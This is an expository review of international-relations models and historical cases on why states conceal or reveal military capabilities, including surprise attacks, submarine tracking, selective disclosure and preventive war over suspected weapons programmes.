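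Lindsey thinks such proof is often available. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The garrison's commander had already heard several exaggerated demands for surrender and would not believe another. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and he surrendered without a battle. Bismarck did something similar in 1887 when he showed Russia his secret treaty with Austria. Neither the garrison nor Russia could do much about what it had learned.

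Proving its strength is less attractive to a state if its rival can act on the proof. In the example, A gets 0.8 after proving its strength only because it can demand the most that B will concede. Suppose the two sides instead split equally what they save by avoiding war. A strong A would get 0.5 from fighting an armed B, and B would get 0.2, which leaves 0.3 to share and gives A 0.65. If A could attack without warning, which Slantchev's model does not allow, it would expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it would do better to keep its strength secret and fight, even if it could prove that strength perfectly. B would promise A more than 0.7 to avoid the attack, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it knew what to prepare for.

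Lindsey's own model is about the choice of military strategy. A can attack by a familiar route or by one whose prospects only A knows, and B must decide which route to guard. The table gives A's chance of winning in an example with invented numbers.

| A's attack | B guards that route | B guards the other route |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Secret route, strong A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Secret route, weak A | 0.1 | 0.2 |

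A can reveal the truth about the secret route at any time without expense, and B will be certain to believe it. Lindsey assumes that the two sides then settle and split equally what they save by not fighting. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, a strong A gets 0.4 from revealing and a weak A gets 0.2. But if B does not know A's type and is equally likely to guard either route, a strong A wins 60% of the time and is left with 0.5 after the losses of war, so it prefers war to the settlement it could have had by revealing its strength.

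Weak states sometimes fight in this model too. A weak A that attacks by the familiar route wins 30% of the time, because B may be guarding the other route, and its net payoff is 0.2, the same as it would get by admitting its weakness. A strong A can surprise B only if weak states sometimes fight. If only strong states fought, B would know which route to guard as soon as war began, and a strong A would gain nothing by fighting instead of settling.

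B can prevent war by offering enough to satisfy a weak A. Any A that still wants to fight must then be strong, so B guards the secret route and a strong A does better to reveal its strength. But B will not make this offer when it thinks strong opponents are rare. Lindsey also finds that war is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable. If surprise has very little value, A reveals its strength and settles, and if it has a great deal, B makes the generous offer.

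The secrets most likely to lead to war are therefore those that would help the rival fight better if revealed. Such secrets seem to be common. Lindsey cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968. In nearly three quarters of them, the surprise was about where the attack would come, not just whether it would. But the survey covers only attempted attacks, so it doesn't show how often states with such secrets chose to settle.

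### A hidden route and a feared invasion

Lindsey's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had occupied Kuwait, and the United States had openly assembled a large army nearby. Both governments expected a direct assault on Kuwait to cause about 10,000 American casualties, a number the White House considered unacceptable. The Iraqis hoped such losses would make the Americans negotiate. But American planners could also attack through the desert to the west, a "left hook" that they expected to cause only 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. Iraq put its best forces in Kuwait, including more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches, and the Americans won easily.

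Before the ground offensive in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could have proved to Iraq that the "left hook", a flanking attack through the desert west of Kuwait, was possible. The attack relied on satellite navigation, and most of the receivers were commercial models that Iraqi agents could have bought in shops. Iraq controlled the desert and could have tested the receivers by driving a few vehicles across it. But if the Iraqi government had believed the warning, it could have moved its troops west, so the United States kept quiet.

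The case shows clearly why a strong state might stay silent. It is weaker evidence that silence caused the war, because nobody knows whether Iraq would have left Kuwait if it had learned of the plan. The information was also available to Iraqi commanders who looked for it, so Iraq was mistaken partly because it failed to imagine such a plan.

Lindsey's other case, the start of the Seven Years' War in Europe in 1756, involves two great powers and the opposite error. Britain believed that France was about to invade across the English Channel. France had no troop transports in the Channel ports, but it pretended to prepare for an invasion while it planned to seize Minorca, a British island in the Mediterranean. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and sent a weak squadron to Minorca too late. France took the island, and Britain declared war.

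In the standard bargaining model, a state that overestimates its rival only concedes more than it needs to. In Lindsey's account, Britain's overestimate led it to guard the wrong place instead of making concessions, and this made an attack worthwhile. British and French forces were already fighting in North America, so the deception explains when and where the wider war began better than the conflict itself.

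### States that make their own secrets

So far A has started with a secret and had to decide whether to keep it. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* shows how secrets can arise between states that begin without any. Each state chooses how heavily to arm, and the two then bargain without having seen each other's choice.

Suppose each state could predict exactly how heavily the other would arm, and they always settled peacefully. Either state could then secretly skip the expense of arming and get the same settlement, because its rival would not notice. But a rival that expected this would demand more, which would again give the state a reason to arm. No predictable level of arms is stable, so each state arms unpredictably and sometimes makes a demand that a well-armed opponent refuses. According to Lindsey, the danger of war disappears in this model if the states can reveal their arms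 perfectly.

Countries may still fight when they can see each other's arms. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to attack. If both armed heavily and never fought, either could save money by arming slightly less, since its rival would not start a costly war over a small advantage. But if both armed lightly, either could gain by arming heavily and attacking.

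The countries therefore vary their arms unpredictably, even though each knows the other's arms when it decides whether to attack. They sometimes choose low "dove" levels that invite attack and sometimes high "hawk" levels that let them attack doves. At other times they choose intermediate "deterrent" levels, which discourage a hawk but are not worth their cost against a dove. In one example, the winner takes half of the loser's future output, and each country values next year's output half as much as this year's. Peace without arms is possible if war costs each country at least half a year's output, and certain war is possible if it costs each no more than an eighth of a year's output. Between these figures, every equilibrium leaves both war and peace possible.

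The two models differ because countries in the basic version of Jackson and Morelli's model cannot make binding agreements. A dove can see that it faces a hawk and would like to buy it off, but neither can trust the other to keep the bargain, so seeing a rival's arms is not enough to prevent war. Adding a chance of a binding settlement makes war less likely overall, but countries also choose hawk levels of arms more often, so war becomes more likely whenever a settlement turns out to be impossible.

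This danger may not arise between great powers with nuclear weapons. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) points out that rational states will not fight if the cost of war is overwhelmingly high, even when they choose their own arms. The incentive to hide strength matters most where leaders think they can keep a war limited.

There is some historical evidence that seeing a new weapon in use reduces the danger of conflict. Gibilisco and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that doubt about how well cannon worked fuelled conflict at first. Battlefield demonstrations later reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs closer together. Unlike a clandestine capability, cannon still worked after everyone had seen them fire.

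### What silence reveals

A government facing a silent opponent has to decide whether the opponent is weak or hiding its strength. Silence is good evidence of weakness if the opponent could easily prove its strength and the government could do little with the knowledge. Under those conditions, a strong state would have shown its alliance treaty or let the government count its guns, because it would have gained better terms and lost almost nothing.

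Silence is much weaker evidence of weakness when proof of strength would help the rival prepare. In the feint example, B initially thinks A is 50% likely to be strong. A modest demand lowers this estimate to one third. If strong states always revealed themselves, the same demand would lower it to zero. In 1950, the Americans treated China's lack of visible preparation as though a strong China would have revealed itself. But China's army was exposed to air attack and needed surprise, so a strong China had good reason to look much like a weak one.

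The same reasoning may explain secret defensive alliances, even though they deter nobody. Slantchev suggests that a state may hide an alliance because a rival that heard of it would arm or look for allies of its own. A state with no visible allies may therefore have secret ones, particularly if its rival would have time to respond to an alliance it discovered.

States can hide their resolve for similar reasons. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models threats that convey information because making one risks changing how others see a state's intentions. Some resolved states avoid that risk by making no threat, and war can follow because their rivals never learn how determined they are.

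The type of government also affects how much a rival can infer from a state's silence. Slantchev argues that open debate makes it hard for a democracy to hide its willingness to fight. In his model this can be a handicap, because a democracy that is willing to fight warns its rival to prepare, and one that is unwilling cannot pass as willing. Many other scholars consider this openness an advantage because it makes democratic threats more credible. If Slantchev is right, silence from a democracy is better evidence of weakness than silence from a dictatorship. This applies mainly to resolve, because democracies can also keep weapons and war plans secret, as the United States did in 1991.

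A rival's intentions can be hardest to judge when it makes no demands. Stalin later said that the German attack of 1941 had surprised him because Hitler had made no demands on the Soviet Union beforehand. Lindsey's model suggests that the lack of demands was a poor reason for reassurance, because a state that expects to gain more from surprise than from any settlement its rival would offer has no reason to open negotiations.

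## When states reveal clandestine capabilities in peacetime

China in 1950 and the United States in 1991 hid their plans when battle was close and surprise would soon be useful. But rival great powers spend most of their time at peace, and a secret weapon may be obsolete before any war begins. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state can gain more from revealing a clandestine capability to its rival than it loses in military effectiveness.

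A state that reveals a capability may deter its rival, reassure its allies or push the rival into spending more on defence. It gets these benefits whether or not there is a war, but the military advantage it gives up matters only if there is one. Suppose a clandestine capability raises state A's chance of winning a war against state B from 0.5 to 0.8, and B could cancel it completely once it knew. If war is certain, A loses 0.3 of the value of winning on average by disclosing it. If the chance of war during the capability's useful life is 5%, the expected loss is only 0.015, and a slightly better bargaining position in peacetime could outweigh that.

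### When disclosure is cheap

In Green and Long's theory, a state loses more by revealing a capability when the capability is unique, meaning the state has no other way to do the same job, and when the rival is likely to find and deploy a countermeasure quickly.

As an invented example, suppose a responsive rival has a 90% chance of cancelling the capability before a war, and an unresponsive one has a 20% chance. Suppose also that if the capability is replaceable, A has an 80% chance of having a substitute ready.

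| Capability | Rival | Average fall in A's chance of winning, if war comes | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Responsive | 27 points | Conceal |
| Unique | Unresponsive | 6 points | Depends on the political gain |
| Replaceable | Responsive | 5 points | Depends on the political gain |
| Replaceable | Unresponsive | 1 point | Reveal |

According to East German intelligence sources, CANOPY WING was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s that could disrupt the Soviet Union's control of its forces, including its nuclear weapons. Green and Long consider it an easy case for concealment because it was unique and promised a great advantage in war, and because the Soviet Union could fairly easily have repaired the flaws it exploited.

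*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by the same two scholars, describes what seems to be the same work. The Americans had reportedly found a way to stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missile forces, submarines and air forces. They also recorded the voices of Soviet ground controllers so that they could send false instructions to Soviet pilots in a war. East German intelligence evidently heard of the programme despite the secrecy, and the Soviet Union may have repaired its nuclear command links in the mid-1980s.

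The United States made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet air defence forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a civilian airliner. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had happened. The method of interception was useful but not unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence forces were a powerful, rigid bureaucracy that would probably have resisted a major overhaul. Green and Long offer these points only as a likely explanation for the decision. The political gain was in propaganda, so the case provides little evidence about whether disclosure deters.

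### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet missile submarines. States build these submarines to survive a surprise attack and fire back, so a rival that can track them has a very large hidden advantage.

Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so to threaten the United States they had to leave their northern bases and pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, and within it they can carry for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft or attack submarines then found it.

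In the 1960s the US Navy hid how well it could detect submarines with SOSUS, its network of seabed listening devices. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) compares the navy's precautions to those that protected Ultra in the Second World War. Forces that followed up a SOSUS detection used only passive sensors, which listen without emitting sound. Crews often trained against friendly or neutral vessels, especially diesel trawlers, because they sounded like a submarine running its engines near the surface.

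The navy had good reason to worry about countermeasures, since quieter submarines would have made SOSUS largely useless. But Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the navy, said in 1965 that American designers had used "no secrets or no real magic" to quiet their submarines, only patient engineering, and that he expected the Soviet Union to do the same. Soviet designers were in fact slow to make their submarines quieter, perhaps because they did not realise how easily the Americans could hear them.

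From the late 1960s to the early 1970s, American submarines covertly followed Soviet missile submarines, sometimes for an entire patrol. The period became known as the American submarine force's "happy time". In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the ones they were following, so the Soviet navy must have known that the Americans sometimes got close, though not necessarily how often. Even well-informed American civilians misjudged this, including the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought it "inconceivable" that the U.S. Navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long.

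American officials revealed more about their intentions than about their methods. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, reviewed official statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that they consistently implied the United States would attack Soviet missile submarines in a war. The Carter administration denied any such plan, but Perse doubts that Moscow believed the denial. In the 1970s the Soviet navy moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to guard the missile submarines there.

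From 1973 the Soviet Union deployed Delta-class submarines, whose missiles had a range of about 4,000 miles. They could stay close to home, in areas known as bastions, where the rest of the Soviet navy could protect them. The US Navy eventually decided to send its attack submarines into the bastions if war broke out, and in January 1986 its chief, Admiral James Watkins, published an article that said so explicitly. One purpose was to make the Soviet navy keep its best submarines at home to stand guard. Perse argues that the article's bluntness may have surprised Moscow but that its content cannot have.

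By then the Soviet Union had a better source than public statements, because John Walker and the spy ring he recruited had sold it American naval secrets for nearly 20 years. In *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*, a 1985 press report, Watkins said the ring had given the Soviets access to message circuits important to submarine operations. Green and Long report that after the Soviet Union learned how well the Americans could track its submarines, the United States took years to recover even part of the capability.

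The most important Soviet countermeasure was quieting. The Victor III attack submarine, which entered service in 1978, was the first to be quieter than the US Navy had expected. The Akula class, which followed in the mid-1980s, could evade SOSUS. The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine* attributes the improvement to Walker. Walker probably helped, but Watkins said only that the case had "perhaps" contributed to closing the technological gap. American planners had been expecting quieter Soviet submarines for two decades. The Soviet Union also bought a Toshiba milling machine that could make quieter propellers. Longer-range missiles would have been attractive even without spies, because they let submarines avoid the waters where NATO was waiting.

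*Conceal or Reveal?* treats the history of submarine tracking as confirming the theory, and the timing does fit. In the 1960s the United States depended heavily on SOSUS, and quieter submarines would have defeated it. By 1986 the United States also had temporary listening networks that it could lay near the bastions and ships that towed long lines of microphones, so SOSUS was easier to replace. The United States also had less left to hide, because the Soviet Union had already learned so much from Walker.

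But one case cannot rule out other explanations. The navy was asking for a fleet of 100 attack submarines at the time, and a public plan to hunt in Soviet waters helped justify the request. It is also unclear whether the plan would have worked, and most unclassified assessments were pessimistic because sound does not carry as far in shallow water. The plan could still tie down Soviet forces as long as Soviet leaders believed it would work. Russia and China still keep their missile submarines in bastions, according to Stefanick (2025).

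### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state may be able to tell its rivals what it can do without revealing how. Holmes criticises Green and Long for using "capability" to mean a piece of equipment, when the Pentagon uses it to mean the ability to do something. Under the Pentagon's definition, a state could reveal a capability by letting its rivals know that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away, but keep the technical details of the missile and its sensors secret.

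Green and Long had already suggested something similar in 2017, using the example of American stealth aircraft. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth technology worked, but apparently misled it about how. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, which exposed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. The Americans therefore knew what Soviet agents were looking for and could prepare false information for them. One of the CIA's main planners of the deception later claimed that the Pentagon had supplied misleading material on stealth aircraft. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

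This is good evidence that a state can show what a capability does without quickly losing it, but much weaker evidence that doing so deters. Green and Long claim only that the disclosure may have strengthened deterrence, and they cite no Soviet decision that it changed. The CIA also thought what the Soviets had learned about stealth helped them anticipate future threats.

Selective disclosure works best when the rival can see what a capability does without learning how it works. A stealth aircraft can fly past a radar many times without showing the radar's operators how to detect it. But if a state disables a rival's missile by exploiting a software flaw, the rival can examine the failed missile and perhaps find the flaw. If the state only says it could disable the missile, the rival may not believe it.

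### Copying and lack of practice

A rival may also respond to a disclosure by copying the capability. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, an exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that disclosure spreads technology. Copying can be worse for the owner than a countermeasure, which only removes the owner's advantage. A rival that copies a weapon can attack with it and may pass it on to other states. A rival can learn which line of research is worth funding even from a bare announcement that something works.

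The danger that disclosure will help a rival catch up depends on what the rival lacks. If it lacks only the idea, disclosure may be enough. If it lacks skilled engineers or machine tools, it may know about the weapon for years and still be unable to build one. The Soviet Union had this second problem with submarine quieting. Morse said openly in 1965 that the Soviets could copy it, but their submarines did not come close to matching American ones until about 20 years later.

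The French mitrailleuse supports Holmes's other criticism, that secrecy leaves crews without practice. France developed this early machine gun in great secrecy in the 1860s. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) reports that the secrecy left the army few chances to work out how to use the gun, and the gun made little difference in the war with Prussia in 1870. If secrecy makes a weapon less effective, a state loses less by revealing it than the simple calculation suggests.

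Secrecy does not always make a capability hard to practise with. US Navy crews could practise with SOSUS, a network of seabed listening devices, by tracking trawlers and American submarines, and the Navy held a large annual exercise in which its submarines hunted each other. An attack on a rival's command network is harder to rehearse because only the rival has the real network.

### Disclosure that is meant to provoke a response

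Green and Long treat a rival's ability to respond as a reason to keep a capability secret, but Mahnken argues that a state can disclose one in order to provoke a response. It might reveal a weapon so that its rival spends heavily on defences, and it could do this even with a project that had been abandoned or had never existed.

Mahnken proposes five things to consider before revealing a capability: how important the rival thinks it is, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how fast the rival can counter it, how much effort that will take, and how soon the revealing state can make its next move. The two about timing roughly match Green and Long's variables. The main addition is the rival's effort, which Mahnken counts as a benefit. *Selective Disclosure*, a shorter version of the argument in War on the Rocks, lists the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among American successes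 against the Soviet Union.

This strategy can backfire if the rival's response has other uses, as Cote's history of the Alfa submarine shows. The Soviet navy deployed the Alfa in 1970. It could travel at 45 knots and dive deeper than American torpedoes could reach. The US Navy feared a whole fleet of them and spent heavily on better torpedoes. The Soviet Union built only six more, so the Americans had paid to counter a threat that barely existed. But the new torpedoes also worked against the ordinary submarines that made up most of the Soviet fleet. Cote concludes that the Alfa helped the American navy more than the Soviet one.

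Mahnken warns that secrecy can embolden a rival. Even so, he thinks officials are biased towards it, because they can easily imagine the harm from a disclosure but can only guess at the benefit. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr that resembled the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* and, as in the film, kept it secret for some time. The United States made a better choice in 2014, when it declassified the existence of a group of satellites that watch other satellites in high orbit, partly to deter attacks on its own spacecraft.

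### Waiting for a crisis

Mahnken thinks states should reveal capabilities in peacetime, because a new weapon revealed during a crisis is unlikely to override the political motives behind it, and a rival may misread the weapon in the confusion. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu see more value in waiting in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Using a formal model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender, they find three reasons to reveal a secret capability.

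A state may reveal a weapon instead of moving forces towards its rival. This makes sense when the state is much stronger than its rival realises. In a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, the United States might demonstrate a new weapon rather than send more aircraft carriers. This works only if the rival's intelligence agencies notice the demonstration and draw the right conclusion from it.

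If the two sides are about equally strong, a state may reveal a weapon to reduce the risk that its rival will gamble. Jensen and colleagues have in mind a leader who fears a loss and so accepts dangers that would normally be too great. The disclosure is meant to correct the leader's view of the military balance and buy time for talks. This is the least convincing of their reasons, because better information about the odds may not help if the leader is taking risks out of desperation, and a new threat could make the expected loss look even worse.

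A state may also reveal a weapon to make up for poor performance in another war. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons because its setbacks in Ukraine have led NATO to think less of Russian forces. But NATO knows Russia has this motive, so it should discount anything short of a convincing test.

Whether to reveal a capability in peacetime or wait for a crisis depends partly on how long the rival would need to counter it. Disclosure does more military harm in a crisis, because war is more likely, but the rival also has less time to respond. A navy cannot make its submarines quieter in two weeks, but programmers may be able to fix a software flaw in that time, so waiting makes more sense for capabilities that are slow to counter. Waiting is also risky because the rival may already have publicly committed itself to a course it chose without knowing about the capability.

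### Secrets that a government keeps from itself

To weigh these choices, leaders have to know what their own state can do. The United States protects its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which only people on a restricted list may learn about. The Defense Department has a few "super-users" with access to all of its programmes, but they may not know about those of the intelligence agencies, and many intelligence officials cannot see the department's. The few people who know about all the programmes are usually senior and very busy. Green and Long recommend a single committee with a small full-time staff to oversee all such programmes.

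Ignorance of this kind distorted American thinking early in the Cold War. In the 1950s most strategists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, thought the United States could not find Soviet air bases well enough to attack them. But American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, many of them former prisoners of war, and used their reports to locate military targets. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew how good the intelligence was, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to air force audiences.

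A government that underrates its own strength may do no more than make some needless concessions. The danger of war is greater when only some officials know about a secret programme. Diplomats who are unaware of it may negotiate as though it did not exist, while military planners count on it. The rival then sees modest demands and has no reason to suspect hidden strength.

### The secrets that stay hidden

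Green and Long's theory implies that peacetime disclosure will not remove the most dangerous secrets, because states have the strongest reasons to hide capabilities that are unique and easy to counter. In the bargaining models, a secret is most likely to lead to war when it gives its owner a large advantage, the rival does not suspect it, and the rival would fight better if it knew. CANOPY WING closely matched these conditions if it worked as described, whereas the 1983 intercepts that Washington released did not.

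Stealth is a partial exception, because the United States could let the Soviet Union learn of this large advantage without revealing how it worked. The capabilities most likely to still be secret when a crisis begins are therefore those whose owners cannot prove what they do without revealing how they work.

A state might reduce the danger by revealing other secrets. Mahnken suggests that a state with a record of unveiling hidden weapons gains a reputation for having more of them, which makes rivals cautious. That reputation could help, but only if it made rivals suspicious enough. In the earlier example, B made a safe offer only when it thought A was more than 60% likely to be strong.

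Capabilities that are easy to counter create another danger when they leak. Suppose B learns of A's secret weapon from a spy and counters it without A noticing. A still thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, but B knows the true chance is 0.5. If war would inflict losses on each side equal to 0.1 of the disputed stakes, A will insist on at least 0.7 of the stakes and B will concede at most 0.6, so no deal satisfies both. A is now too optimistic, and B cannot correct A's mistake without revealing that it has a spy.

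The United States was in roughly this position while John Walker was selling its naval secrets to the Soviet Union. The two countries did not fight, and the cost of a nuclear war is an obvious reason. In the example, a deal becomes possible again once the combined costs of war reach 0.3.

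## Suspected secret programmes and preventive war

A state that suspects its rival is still developing a secret weapon has another reason to fight, because it may be able to win now but not later. This is the commitment problem again, since nobody can hold the rival to today's terms once it is stronger.

### How large a shift leads to war

Powell worked out how large the shift has to be. Suppose A and B divide a prize that yields 1 every year. B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 this year but will be 0.1 from next year on. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield, and both states value a given yield next year at 95% of the same yield now. Owning the whole prize for ever is then worth 20.

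If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year, which is worth 8 in total. If B waits, A will be able to win 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting and will accept nothing less. That leaves B at most 0.28 a year. Even if A handed over the entire prize this year, B would get only

1 + 0.95 × 0.28 × 20 = 6.32,

so it attacks. A would gladly promise B 0.4 a year to prevent this, but by next year A could get more by threatening war.

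If Δ is the fall in B's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys, a B that cares enough about the future will attack when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

The left side is what B gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what war destroys. When B's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, Δ is 0.4 and B attacks if d is below about 0.29. At d = 0.3, B would get 0.35 a year by fighting and 0.37 by waiting, so it would wait.

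The speed of the shift matters because a slow one gives A time to compensate B. If B's chance fell to 0.1 over ten years instead of one, A could let B keep nearly the whole prize in the meantime. That would be worth about 11 to B, more than the 8 it could get by fighting. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) finds that allies limit how strong they make an alliance, or how fast they build it, to avoid provoking a shared enemy. A state can't use this method with a secret programme because its rival can't see the limits.

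### Arming openly and arming in secret

Powell's example takes the shift in power as given. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) instead begins with a state's choice of whether to start a weapons programme. The state may decide against one if its rival would attack.

Suppose A and B will split a prize worth 1 equally if A does not arm. A can spend 0.15 on a programme that would let it take 0.8 and leave B with 0.2. If B attacks before the programme is finished, each side ends up with 0.4, whether or not A was arming.

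If B can see everything A does, it will attack any programme A starts, because attacking leaves B with 0.4 rather than 0.2. A would then be left with 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so the threat of preventive war deters it from arming and there is no war.

If B cannot see whether A is arming, this no longer works. If B never attacked, A would arm in secret and present B with a finished weapon. If A were certain to arm, B would attack. In equilibrium, both states therefore act unpredictably, with A arming one time in three and B attacking half the time.

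| What B can see | B's return from attacking | Chance that A arms | Chance that B attacks | Share of attacks that hit an unarmed A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | No attacks |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 5 in 6 |

The last row illustrates Debs and Monteiro's least intuitive result, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. When attacking becomes more attractive, B is willing to strike on weaker suspicion. A responds by arming less often, but B still attacks half the time.

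B can keep the peace with imperfect intelligence. If B has more than a 37.5% chance of detecting a programme in time, A does better not to arm, even if B never attacks without proof. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, similarly summarise Debs and Monteiro as finding that a weak state facing a strong one with very good intelligence will not start a programme that would shift the balance of power.

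Secrecy therefore helps A most when B suspects nothing. If B had never imagined that A had a programme, A could arm safely and end up with 0.65 after paying for it. Once B suspects that A may be arming, secrecy exposes A to attack even if A has no programme.

### Why an innocent state may refuse inspection

An unarmed A could try to avoid an attack by letting inspectors in. In the example, it expects 0.45 if B can see nothing and would get 0.5 by proving that it had no programme, so it gains only if inspection harms it by less than 0.05. Inspection might expose vulnerabilities to another enemy or make the government look weak at home.

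In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the main unknown is this harm. Some governments would admit inspectors to avoid an attack, others would rather be attacked, and the rival cannot tell which kind it faces. The rival's intelligence service is right more often than not. An innocent state may refuse inspection and be attacked even when that service has correctly reported that it has no bomb.

This can be rational for the attacker. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is arming, and B's intelligence is right 80% of the time. After a report that A has no programme, the chance that A has one is still about 37%. In the earlier example, B attacks when the chance is above one third, so it still attacks after this report.

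Better intelligence makes a potential attacker more cautious, even after an alarming report, because it changes what the suspected state does. If accurate intelligence deters most secret programmes, an alarm is more likely to be false. For example, if only one state in twenty is arming and intelligence is right 90% of the time, the chance of a real programme after an alarm is 32%, so the potential attacker holds back.

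In Baliga and Sjöström's model, ambiguity could discourage a state from building weapons. Jelnov and colleagues find that poorer intelligence never makes building less likely and sometimes makes it more likely. The results differ because Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist wants to attack only an unarmed state, whereas the attacker in the newer model wants to destroy the weapons, so an unarmed state risks being attacked when the attacker is unsure whether it has any.

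### Watching a programme over time

Weapons programmes usually take years, so a rival can wait and watch before deciding whether to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a programme with two stages. In each period the programme may advance, and the rival may learn which stage it has reached. The rival attacks if it learns that the programme is in the second stage, close to success. If it learns that the programme is still in the first stage, it can relax for a while, but its suspicion grows when it gets no news.

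Bas and Coe give a formula for how strongly a rival should suspect that a secret programme is close to success. If the programme has a 20% chance each year of completing its current stage, the rival should put the chance that it is close at 17% after one year without news, 38% after three and 50% after five. A rival willing to attack at 50% would therefore strike after five years without news, and half of such attacks would hit a programme still in its first stage. Bas and Coe call these mistaken wars. The programme may also succeed before the rival notices how far it has come.

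The rival attacks sooner if the new weapon would shift power more, or if war would be less damaging. Better monitoring makes the rival more willing to wait, because it can expect to learn more, and this makes mistaken wars less common. But waiting can also give the programme time to succeed, so improving poor monitoring may make proliferation more likely. Sabotage that slows the programme's last stage can have the same effect, because a rival that feels less urgency may wait too long.

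In related work, Bas and Coe find that a state will agree to stop its programme only if costly conflict would otherwise follow, and that deals are most likely either very early or when the programme seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme.

Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of the historical outcomes. But some of the cases they coded fit this explanation poorly. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian one in the 1980s, while all three programmes were still in the first stage. These air strikes on particular sites were much smaller undertakings than a war, so the attackers had less reason to wait.

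### When the ability to strike cheaply backfires

Limited strikes of this kind look like an alternative to preventive war. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, calls them "hassling", a term that also covers sabotage, cyberattacks and support for rebels. A state's ability to hassle is partly public and partly hidden. For example, in 2007 Syria knew that Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but probably did not know that Israel had a cyberweapon that could disrupt Syrian air defences.

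In Schram's model, a rising state chooses how far to advance a programme that its rival can see, without knowing whether the rival will respond with strikes or war. The hidden part of the rival's ability usually helps the rival, because the rising state may hold back out of caution, but improving the public part can leave the rival worse off.

In one of Schram's numerical examples, there is an 80% chance that the rival is good at limited strikes and a 20% chance that it is worse at them and would go to war over a large programme. At first, choosing a large programme over a small one would gain the rising state 0.05 against the first kind of rival but lose it 0.375 against the second, so it chooses the small one. The rival then visibly improves its ability to strike, which raises the gain from a large programme to 0.175 and lowers the loss to 0.35. The rising state now chooses the large programme.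 The chance of war rises from zero to 20%, and neither kind of rival is better off.

Schram calls this emboldening. A public improvement can also make the rival predictable. If the rival is known to be very good at strikes, its hidden abilities have less effect on what it will do, so the rising state can push its programme closer to the point at which the rival would fight. Selective disclosure can therefore backfire when the revealed capability makes a state look less likely to go to war.

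### Iraq in 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their main stated reason was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro argue that the invasion happened because Iraq could not commit itself to staying without nuclear weapons and the United States could not establish that Iraq was not developing them.

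The case fits their model well in one respect. In the model, a state that expects an easy preventive war should be willing to fight on weak evidence, and American leaders expected to defeat the Iraqi army easily, as they had in 1991. The war turned out to be long and expensive, but the model depends on what the attacker expected.

It is harder to explain why Saddam Hussein did so little to prove he had no such weapons. He let United Nations inspectors into Iraq before the war but did not cooperate fully with them. According to Jelnov and colleagues, many members of his own ruling circle thought he had the weapons, and revealing the truth would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world. He also feared it would encourage Iran and Israel to attack.

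Saddam faced both kinds of attacker on which the models of ambiguity disagree. Iran might attack if it knew that Iraq was weak, so doubt about Iraq's weapons offered some protection. But the United States wanted to remove the weapons, so the same doubt gave it a reason to invade. Iraq could not reassure the United States that it had no such weapons without revealing its weakness to Iran.

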